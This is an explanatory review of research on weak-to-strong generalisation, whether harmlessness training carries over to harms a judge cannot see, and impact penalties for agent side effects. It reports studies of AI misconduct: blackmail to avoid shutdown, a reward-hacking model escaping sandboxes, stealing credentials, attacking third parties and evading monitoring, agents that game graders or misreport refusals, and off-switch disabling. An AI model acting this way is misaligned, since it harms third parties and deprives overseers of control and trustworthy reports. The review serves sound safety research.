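In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small models to stand in for people who supervise models more capable than they are. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. That copy's score is the ceiling, the best the student could have done with perfect supervision.

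They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

- performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 18 of a possible 30 points, for a value of 0.6. A value of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with perfect labels.

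The students almost always beat their teachers, even though training pushed them to reproduce the teachers' labels, including the mistakes. This effect is known as weak-to-strong generalisation. When GPT-4 learned from a teacher roughly as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% of the gap to nearly 80%.

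Students did less well on other tasks. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only somewhat weaker, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. They did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap. This is the most worrying result for conduct, because reward models in RLHF are used to make the same prediction.

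Later work has explained part of the effect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether differences in what the two models know could explain how a student that would score 60% alone could learn from a 70% teacher and reach 75%. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that the student needs pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of general data, to learn from the teacher's noisy labels. A pre-trained student can even overcome some of the teacher's systematic bias.

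So the teacher only has to point the student towards what the student already knows about harm, without explaining what harm is. Burns and colleagues also hoped the method would work this way. They argued that a model able to write complicated code should have some idea whether the code does what the user asked. Sun and colleagues found that agents could spot most of their own vulnerabilities when asked, which suggests that agents often have this knowledge.

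But the performance gap recovered depends only on how many answers are right. For harmlessness, it matters a great deal which ones are wrong.

### Forty harms the teacher can't see

Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The teacher recognises 60 of those but mistakes the other 40, such as writing an archive importer that an attacker can exploit, for harmless ones. It labels 60 actions harmful and 940 harmless, so 96% of its labels are correct. A student that copies this teacher perfectly is also 96% accurate, but catches none of the 40 harmful actions the teacher missed.

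Suppose the teacher understands every kind of harm but mislabels 4% of actions at random. Its labels are also 96% correct, but a student can average out the mistakes because they are random. Among five nearly identical actions, the chance that at least three are mislabeled is only about one in 1,700. If the five actions are all exploitable importers, a teacher that doesn't know about the attack will mislabel all of them, and more examples will only make the student surer that such importers are safe.

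Burns and colleagues tested this by creating sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. When they flipped labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When the student could easily predict the teacher's mistakes, it was hardly more accurate than the labels. In an extreme version, they added the teacher's answer to every question, so the student could simply copy it. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Rewarding confidence raised this only to about 5%.

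Longer training can also lead students to copy more of their teachers' mistakes. When predicting people's preferences, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they learned those mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and warns against training the student too long. Burns and colleagues could identify the best moment to stop because they had the correct answers, which a developer lacks when its overseers can't see the harm.

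A good overall score can hide the problem. Suppose the teacher misses the 40 invisible harms and also makes 60 random mistakes on other actions, for a score of 90%. A student that corrects every random mistake but still misses all 40 harms scores 96%. It has recovered 0.6 of the gap between the teacher's score and a ceiling of 100%, the same as in the earlier example. Testing whether harmlessness carries over therefore requires counting those 40 harms separately.

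Developers could try to remove the bad labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that uses a teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, then trains the student only on those. That could help when the teacher's internal activity shows uncertainty that its label doesn't. It probably helps less when the teacher has no knowledge of malicious archives, since its internal activity would show no uncertainty when it labels a dangerous importer.

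### Two rules that fit the same examples

Even if the developer filters out all 40 actions with bad labels, the 960 correct labels that remain don't determine what the student learns. The student could fit them all by learning to avoid harm or by learning to avoid whatever the teacher would recognise as harm. These rules differ only on actions like the missing 40, so more data of the same kind can't show which one the student has learned. Leaving the 40 in the data with the label "harmless" is worse, because the rule about the teacher then fits all 1,000 labels and the rule about harm fits only 960.

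What the student learns must therefore depend on something other than these labels, such as its earlier training or which rule is easier to represent. This gives some reason for optimism, because a model that has read about theft, fraud and hacking may represent harm more easily than one teacher's particular blind spots. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to do so.

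However, they warned that this could change. Their student models had little reason to learn how a small model makes mistakes, but future models will probably have learned very well what people believe and overlook. Such a model may easily be able to predict what a human reviewer would say, and giving that answer would earn full marks in training.

A habit learned on some training tasks has already carried over to others, on a small scale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments during training. It had picked up the habit on tasks that mentioned a reviewer, then continued on tasks that didn't. It also learned to add excessive disclaimers to raise its honesty score. Anthropic discarded three days of training in February and changed the tasks.

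Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn a high score and does that. A reward-seeking model can behave well. For example, it may notice that it could pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the program, but decide not to because a grader would probably catch it. An honest agent would submit the same code, and the two would behave differently only when the reward-seeking model believed that nobody could catch it. Overseers would most want to rely on the model in those cases.

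Earlier training can affect which rule a model learns from examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different specifications. This is encouraging for developers, who can choose the documents, but it also confirms that examples of good behaviour can fail to determine a model's values.

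An agent that has learned the right rule can still cause harm out of ignorance. The agents in the LocalAI case couldn't have known which files were private just from wanting to avoid harm, although that might have led them to ask.

### Advice that changed an agent's behaviour

The best evidence that good conduct carries over to new settings began with a case where it failed to. Anthropic's harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In fictional scenarios where they acted as agents, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened mainly because the training had included so little tool use, and good behaviour in chats hadn't carried over well enough to work with tools.

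They then compared ways of closing the gap, mostly by training Claude Sonnet 4 further. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios designed to lead the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model resists temptation | 15% |
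| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| Chats in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |
| The same chats without a final revision of the answers | 19% |

The advice was very different from the test because the user had the dilemma, and the model had no tools and nothing to gain. Yet the advice worked as well as the largest set of scenarios resembling the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

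The last row suggests that the quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. In the final revision, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, advice on the same dilemmas had almost no effect. Examples of correct behaviour without good reasons also did little, even when they closely resembled the test.

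The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on such audits. They warn that it can make things worse for overseers, because it removes the visible misbehaviour but leaves most of the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

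Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored well because it recognised the tests, a problem the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes. Training on thousands of similar scenarios could plausibly teach a model to recognise that type of scenario. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are somewhat less vulnerable to this objection, because Anthropic pre-trained that model before publishing the blackmail scenario, and because the chats about ethical dilemmas look nothing like the test.

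Training on a large set of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the researchers hadn't aimed the stories at blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to chat-based training tasks also reduced misbehaviour, even though the model never needed the tools. The benefit of the documents persisted through further reinforcement learning, at least on tasks aimed at harmlessness.

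These results show conduct spreading from one topic to another and from talk to action, but not from visible harms to invisible ones. Blackmail is obvious to anyone who reads the transcript, and the model that revised the training answers understood what was wrong with it. A model trained this way might still write the exploitable importer, either because it doesn't notice the danger or because it has learned to please a judge who doesn't notice it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack on tasks that encourage it.

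Similar caution applies to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). Claude worked autonomously on ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, and found training methods that improved scores on the targeted benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. This result is useful, but the ineffective training in Kutasov and colleagues' study also improved scores on a targeted benchmark.

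### What 80 flawed tasks taught a model

Anthropic has also tested how far bad conduct spreads. Researchers trained Hacker-Opus, a model of the same class as Claude Opus, on 80 of the company's own reinforcement learning environments where a model could cheat (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). Models had already cheated on some of these environments in real training runs, and reviewers had found loopholes in the rest.

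The model learned to cheat on the tasks, as expected, but it also did much worse things in simulated cybersecurity tests, where it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. In one simulation, based on the UK AISI incident, it was told that it was on the real internet and that nothing outside the test was a permitted target, but it attacked a third party's systems after describing them as real. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons, and carried out an attack itself.

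Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, to give advice on building biological weapons when a grader favoured it, and to evade safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

The comparison with the earlier version can't fully separate the effect of cheating from that of additional reinforcement learning. A model trained on the same 80 tasks with the loopholes closed would be a better comparison. The results for the public models, which had also been through plenty of reinforcement learning, make it less likely that this training alone was responsible. Another model simulated all the tool results, so it is uncertain what Hacker-Opus would do on a real network. The researchers also used a far higher concentration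 of flawed tasks than a careful company would.

But ordinary training also includes some such tasks. When Anthropic froze its production environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

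Where there was no obvious grader, Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it aimed to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. They describe it as a model that tries to get a high score on whatever it is doing. This pattern made the model very hard to detect with ordinary alignment tests.

Such a model may still be unsafe on uncheckable tasks, because those tasks usually have a grader who can't see the harm. If a reviewer approves the importer after reading a summary, Hacker-Opus would have an incentive to write a good summary but none to make the importer safe. Lang and colleagues derived the same incentive mathematically for judges who see only part of what happened.

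### How far does cheating spread?

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the original 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code by showing them examples of it. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. A model that reward hacks, however, discovers its tricks by trial and error.

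In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that was closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. The model learned to cheat, and also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage. Some of the sabotage targeted the research project's own code.

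Ordinary safety training on chats then made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Broader safety training worked better. So did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour no longer spread to other situations. This is further evidence that what a model learns depends on more than which actions earn a reward. When cheating is forbidden, a model that cheats may also learn that it is the sort of agent that breaks rules, which it has no reason to learn when cheating is allowed.

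Other experiments have found that learning to cheat has less effect on a model's other behaviour. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, a model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to do so in unfamiliar settings, but it mostly cheated where cheating was easy, and its behaviour hardly changed otherwise. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up Anthropic's work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found only part of the effect.

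These results differ on how malicious a cheating model becomes, but in all of them it keeps trying to win by improper means. Even the milder result is bad for side effects, because an agent can cause harm without intending to if it starts to ignore everything that doesn't affect its score.

Researchers can also test directly whether a model puts its grader's preferences first. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a method that uses invented documents to teach a model that its grader likes one thing and that another authority, such as its users or the law, likes something else. Researchers do this with copies of the model from different stages of reinforcement learning and track whose preferences each copy follows. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find that reinforcement learning made it favor its grader. Reinforcement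 learning evidently doesn't turn every model into a reward seeker, but a result from one model by one developer isn't enough to establish how common the problem is.

### Why insiders remain doubtful

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In the experience of Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies models' internal workings, efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement, not a measured rate, but it comes from people who have investigated the company's worst incidents.

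It contradicts Kutasov and colleagues less than it may seem to. They also found that the obvious approach, training on examples of the desired behaviour, generalised badly. They got better results after many attempts to improve the data, and they measured those results on a few known scenarios. Anthropic released Mythos 5 after adopting the new methods for its production models, and the model still attacked real systems. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a security exercise with no permitted solution to test whether a model will stop.

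Lindsey also points out that overseers may find it harder to learn what a model is thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An agent that avoids harm and one that avoids detection act the same way on checkable tasks, so their reasoning is one of the few things that might distinguish them. If their reasoning isn't written down, researchers have to look for it in the model's internal activity, and the tools for this are still immature.

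Lower rates of cheating don't establish whether good conduct carries over to uncheckable tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A model might cheat less because it is honest, or because it has become better at predicting which cheats people would notice.

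### Tests that reach what the judge missed

To test whether good conduct carries over to uncheckable tasks, researchers need actions that the judge couldn't assess during training but the evaluators can. They can arrange this by withholding the correct answers from the judge during training and giving them only to the evaluators.

The experiments by Burns and colleagues meet this condition. In the most relevant one, they trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct answers, and tested them on puzzles rated as very hard. The training improved results on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones the models were trained on. On the hardest puzzles, the trained models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the rest, although harder training examples generally helped. However, these tasks mostly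 measure ability. A model may fail a hard puzzle because it can't find the move, whereas an agent may take a harmful action even when it can identify the action as harmful.

Hacker-Opus meets the condition in a different way, because the automatic graders rewarded cheating they couldn't recognise, while the researchers knew which tasks had loopholes. But this experiment examined how bad conduct that a judge had missed carried over to new situations. The advice experiment started with good conduct but tested it on harms that a judge would have seen. Neither experiment tests whether good conduct learned on tasks a judge can check carries over to tasks where the judge can't detect harm.

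Wu and colleagues' security benchmark could provide such a test. Researchers could train one agent with a judge that penalises memory mistakes but does not check for request forgery, then run the hidden attacks for both. A second agent, trained with a judge that checks only whether the code works, would provide a baseline for request forgery without security training. If the first agent also wrote fewer forgery flaws than the second, some of its caution would have spread to a harm that neither judge penalised. Researchers would have to choose tasks where the agent has the facts it needs, since otherwise they would be measuring missing information, as in the LocalAI case.

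Such a test is safe because the attacks run against copies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, focuses on situations where an AI system could really succeed in going rogue. Developers can't risk a failure in those situations, so they have to train and test the model in safer ones and rely on its good conduct carrying over. A capable agent may also notice that a server is a copy, so even a good result would leave some doubt about how the agent behaves when the consequences are real.

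## Can side effects be penalised without listing them in advance?

In small simulated worlds, researchers have built penalties that stop agents from damaging things nobody told them to protect. Each penalty, however, covers only changes to the features included in its description of the world. Published work on language-model agents mostly measures side effects, and attempts to penalise them seem to be rare.

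### Why nobody can finish the list

Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent whose objective covers only one part of its environment may cause a major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on its task. Designers cannot penalise every possible disruption by name, because some occur to them only after the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that surfaced only once people in Asia were using the machine. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police also resulted from a gap in a list of forbidden actions.

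An impact measure replaces the list with a single number for how much an agent has changed its surroundings. After each step, the agent receives:

- total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state against which the agent's impact is measured. The distance between s and s′ is given by d, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised.

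Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible changes, because a ban would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a well-chosen penalty weight β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

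### Two measures and one deleted file

The simplest way to measure distance from the baseline is by how hard it would be to return to it. Krakovna and colleagues found that this measure gives the maximum penalty for breaking either one vase or a hundred, because both make the baseline unreachable, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking more.

Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states have become harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps on the shortest route from state x to state y and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If there is no route, R is 0. (This is the version for a world without chance events.) The distance is the average loss over the set S of all states:

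- d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over every state y in S

Suppose a world contains one file and has two states, "present" and "deleted". The agent can delete the file in one step and, if a backup exists, restore it in one step. Let γ be 0.9 and let the baseline be "present". From the baseline, "present" has a reachability of 1 and "deleted" has a reachability of 0.9.

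Deleting a file that has a backup lowers the reachability of "present" from 1 to 0.9. It also makes "deleted" easier to reach, which counts as zero loss, so the average loss across the two states is 0.05. Without a backup, the reachability of "present" drops from 1 to 0 and the average loss is 0.5, ten times as much. This difference arises without anyone having to tell the agent that deleting files without a backup is bad.

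Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which looks at goals instead of states. The designer picks a set G of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue and which serve only to calculate the penalty. For each goal g, V_g(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from state s if it did pursue g. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the distance is the average change:

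- d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|G|) · Σ |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|, summed over every goal g in G

In the file example, one auxiliary goal could give a point for every step on which the file exists, and another could give a point for every step on which its disk space is free. If a point counts 10% less for each step it is delayed, a goal that gives a point on every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the points start one step later, the goal is worth 9.

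| State | "File exists" | "Space is free" | d_AU | d_RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: file present | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleted, with backup | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Deleted, no backup | 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the total change by the total an agent could collect after doing nothing. Here the changes would be 2 and 11 points out of 19, or about 11% and 58%.

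Both measures give the same result whether the file is a doctoral thesis or a temporary log. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but it brings back some of the work of specifying what matters.

The measures also differ in how they treat gains. Deleting the file made it easier to have free space, which d_AU counts as impact and d_RR does not. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that would be shut down if it did nothing could disable its off switch and keep abilities it would otherwise have lost. This is a gain relative to the baseline, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalise it. Power, in the power-seeking theorems, is roughly the ability to pursue many goals, so penalising gains in that ability also discourages an agent from acquiring more power.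 But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also obstruct improvements people want.

### What to compare the world with

A baseline that seems reasonable can lead an agent to behave strangely. The starting state, for example, works well as a baseline only if nothing but the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for changes from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

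A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces it to a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt can lift the vase off, collect its reward, and then put the vase back to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. An agent that earns its reward for renewing a website's security certificate might revoke the new certificate a minute later, because the old one would have expired if the agent had never acted.

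The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. A penalty based on it counts each change once, when the agent makes it, so undoing the change later does not reduce the total penalty.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate and compare two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting after it acts and one starting after it pauses instead. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment, giving less weight to more distant ones.

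The weights matter a great deal when an agent sets up a nightly job that makes its first deletion 60 days later. If each day counts 10% less than the day before, everything from day 60 onwards makes up 0.9^60, or about 0.2%, of the total weight, so the deletion adds almost nothing to the penalty. If each day counts 1% less, the share is about 55%. The simulation also has to include the job for the deletion to be penalised at all.

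Stepwise inaction can also leave damage unpenalised, because doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but designers would need a different baseline for every kind of task.

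### Results in simulated worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grid worlds. In four, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase and leave it rescued. The full method used stepwise inaction, counted gains and losses, and simulated the delayed effects of each action.

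| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
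| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that most goals depend on the same things, so that preserving an agent's ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

Relative reachability failed twice here because this version compared the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted, and counted only losses. When Krakovna and colleagues combined each measure with stepwise inaction, both did well in the sushi, vase and box worlds. The choice of baseline therefore seems to matter more than the choice of measure.

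They set β separately for each penalty and each world, picking the value that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. Developers who can't observe the side effects don't have such a score. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing useful, then reducing it until the agent works. This only requires developers to be able to check whether the agent did the task, but the first setting at which it works may already allow some damage.

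A larger obstacle was scale, because exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. A disk with 100 files, each either present or deleted, has 2^100 (about 10^30) states and about 10^60 pairs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. It concluded that both measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments.

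In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then got attainable utility preservation to work in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number, which served as the goal's reward. They counted disturbances to green cells as side effects, though neither the task reward nor the penalty referred to those cells.

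| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more side effects than this one in the second and third tasks, but the agent got less reward. The weakness of the starting-state baseline showed again in the last task, where the world changes by itself. The agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually got no reward.

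The results for attainable utility are encouraging, but the researchers tested the agents in their training environments, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more environments. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent stopped moving entirely.

### Changes that cost nothing

All these measures compare descriptions of the world, so they assign zero distance to any change the description omits. In the one-file example, the description records only whether the file exists. If the agent overwrites the contents with nonsense or emails a copy to a stranger, the state is still "present" and the penalty is 0. Raising β doesn't help, because it multiplies a distance of zero.

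Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that an agent may observe a side effect fully, partly or not at all. In their survey, they classify relative reachability and the original version of attainable utility preservation as methods for effects the agent can observe. Neither would penalise the archive importer's flaw if the agent didn't know about malicious archives.

Designers therefore still have to decide what to describe, though this is easier than listing every bad outcome. A description that includes each file's contents covers every way of corrupting a file, including ways nobody has thought of.

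The measures also depend only on what the agent itself can still do. If an agent changes a user's password and remembers the new one, it can still reach every state it could reach before, but the user is locked out.

### Changes in what people believe

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses the password as an example of a side effect on what somebody knows or believes. An agent can cause a false belief by saying something untrue, or by changing something while people aren't looking. It can leave people ignorant by moving things without telling them. Even a true belief can be harmful, for example when an agent gives away a surprise party or tells someone that a shop is open when it isn't safe to go there.

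Such effects may not change anything in the physical world. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that his deleted database could not be recovered. If he had believed it, he might have lost data that he could still have restored.

Klassen and colleagues tested a method in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and a person comes in afterwards. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward proportional to the average of V(h, s) over the people who, by its estimate, might come in. V(h, s) is how well a person can be expected to do when the kitchen is actually in state s but the person has observed only h. The person may expect the dishes to be in their old cupboard, so a kitchen with everything in a handier place can still get a low score.

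Without the extra reward, the robot put the dishes and utensils in the nearest cupboard, and the person lost 7 points searching for them. A person who looked in only one cupboard never finished their task. With the extra reward, the robot put everything back, losing 4 points for the time this took.

In another test, the robot would knock over a "Wet Floor" sign if it took the shortest route, and the person would slip. In a third, leaving a cupboard open would reveal expired food, and the person would eat it and get sick. The robot with the extra reward walked around the sign and closed the cupboard. Another robot, which assumed the person could see everything, did neither.

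The researchers wrote the person's possible strategies by hand, and nobody has such a model of everyone who might read an agent's report. The method also penalises a false belief only if it makes the person do worse at their own task, so it doesn't penalise harmless lies. Beliefs are harder to observe than broken vases, so it is also harder to notice when the penalty isn't working.

### Comparing a system before and after an agent's work

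Computers have one advantage over kitchens, which is that software can record their state almost completely. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, gave language-model agents 224 office tasks in copies of four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. They saved the database before and after each task and calculated three sets:

- added = records in "after" but not in "before"
- deleted = records in "before" but not in "after"
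- modified = records with the same identifier but different contents

Each task comes with a list of expected changes. Any other change fails the task, except in fields the designers chose to ignore, such as timestamps. Pass rates ranged from 29% to 76% across nine models, but an agent could fail either by not finishing the task or by changing something it shouldn't have.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures whether an agent achieved the goal separately from whether it made unauthorised changes. Its benchmark has 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and each task specifies which changes the user has authorised. A program extracts the changes an agent made, repeats them on a copy of the starting state to see whether they achieve the goal, and counts every change outside the authorised set. It would therefore also catch a change that the agent later reversed, which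 comparing the starting and final states would miss.

Eleven models attempted each task once. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of successful ones. About half of the runs with such changes affected someone outside the organisation. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The study covers models from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

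The 12.8% figure includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she has sent two with that subject. The agent is supposed to ask which one, so any change counts as unauthorised. These tasks have no goal to check, so every run also counts as successful. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. That is a better estimate of how often an agent completes a clear request but also does something extra.

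Checking only whether an agent met its goal can miss nearly all the damage. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, compared whole databases after 2,128 runs of customer-service and IT tasks. In one task, the agent must not make a system change until a board has approved it. Three models caused damage in 20 runs of this task, but the benchmark's checker scored 18 of those as successes. It checked only two fields, and in those 18 runs the agents had altered others, such as the description or the closing notes. The transcript can also be misleading. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but said it had refused.

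No model caused damage in every run of a task. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task, so a single run would have about an 84% chance of showing no damage, and it would take about 18 runs to reduce that chance below 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

Khurdi's severity scale also has the hundred-vases problem. It rates a run by its single worst change, so a run in which an agent wrongly reassigned 189 customer cases still counts as low severity.

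These benchmarks replace a list of forbidden effects with a list of permitted ones. The permitted list is much shorter, but somebody has to write one for each task, and people can disagree about what a request permits. At least two of three reviewers agreed with each other on 78 changes from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, and their judgement matched the benchmark on 72 of them.

Comparing a system before and after a task also uses the starting state as the baseline, so it has the same weakness as in the sushi restaurant. On a live system, colleagues keep working while the agent does, and their changes would show up as the agent's. The benchmarks avoid this by giving each run its own copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that by default takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent the net changes, which leaves less time for other people's changes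 to get mixed in. But if a command schedules a deletion for later, its snapshot would show only the new schedule. A snapshot of one machine also doesn't record effects elsewhere, such as a package that other people have installed or a tip that the police have received.

### A penalty for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, usually smaller models, that score each action the agent is considering. The penalty for action a is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action a₀:

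- Δ(a) = Σ |q(a) − q(a₀)|, summed over the overseers' scores q

The agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. During use, the method changes the weight λ by η(ℓ − α) after each step, where ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the user will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ changes. If α is 10% and η is 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel one violation, which keeps the long-run rate near one in ten.

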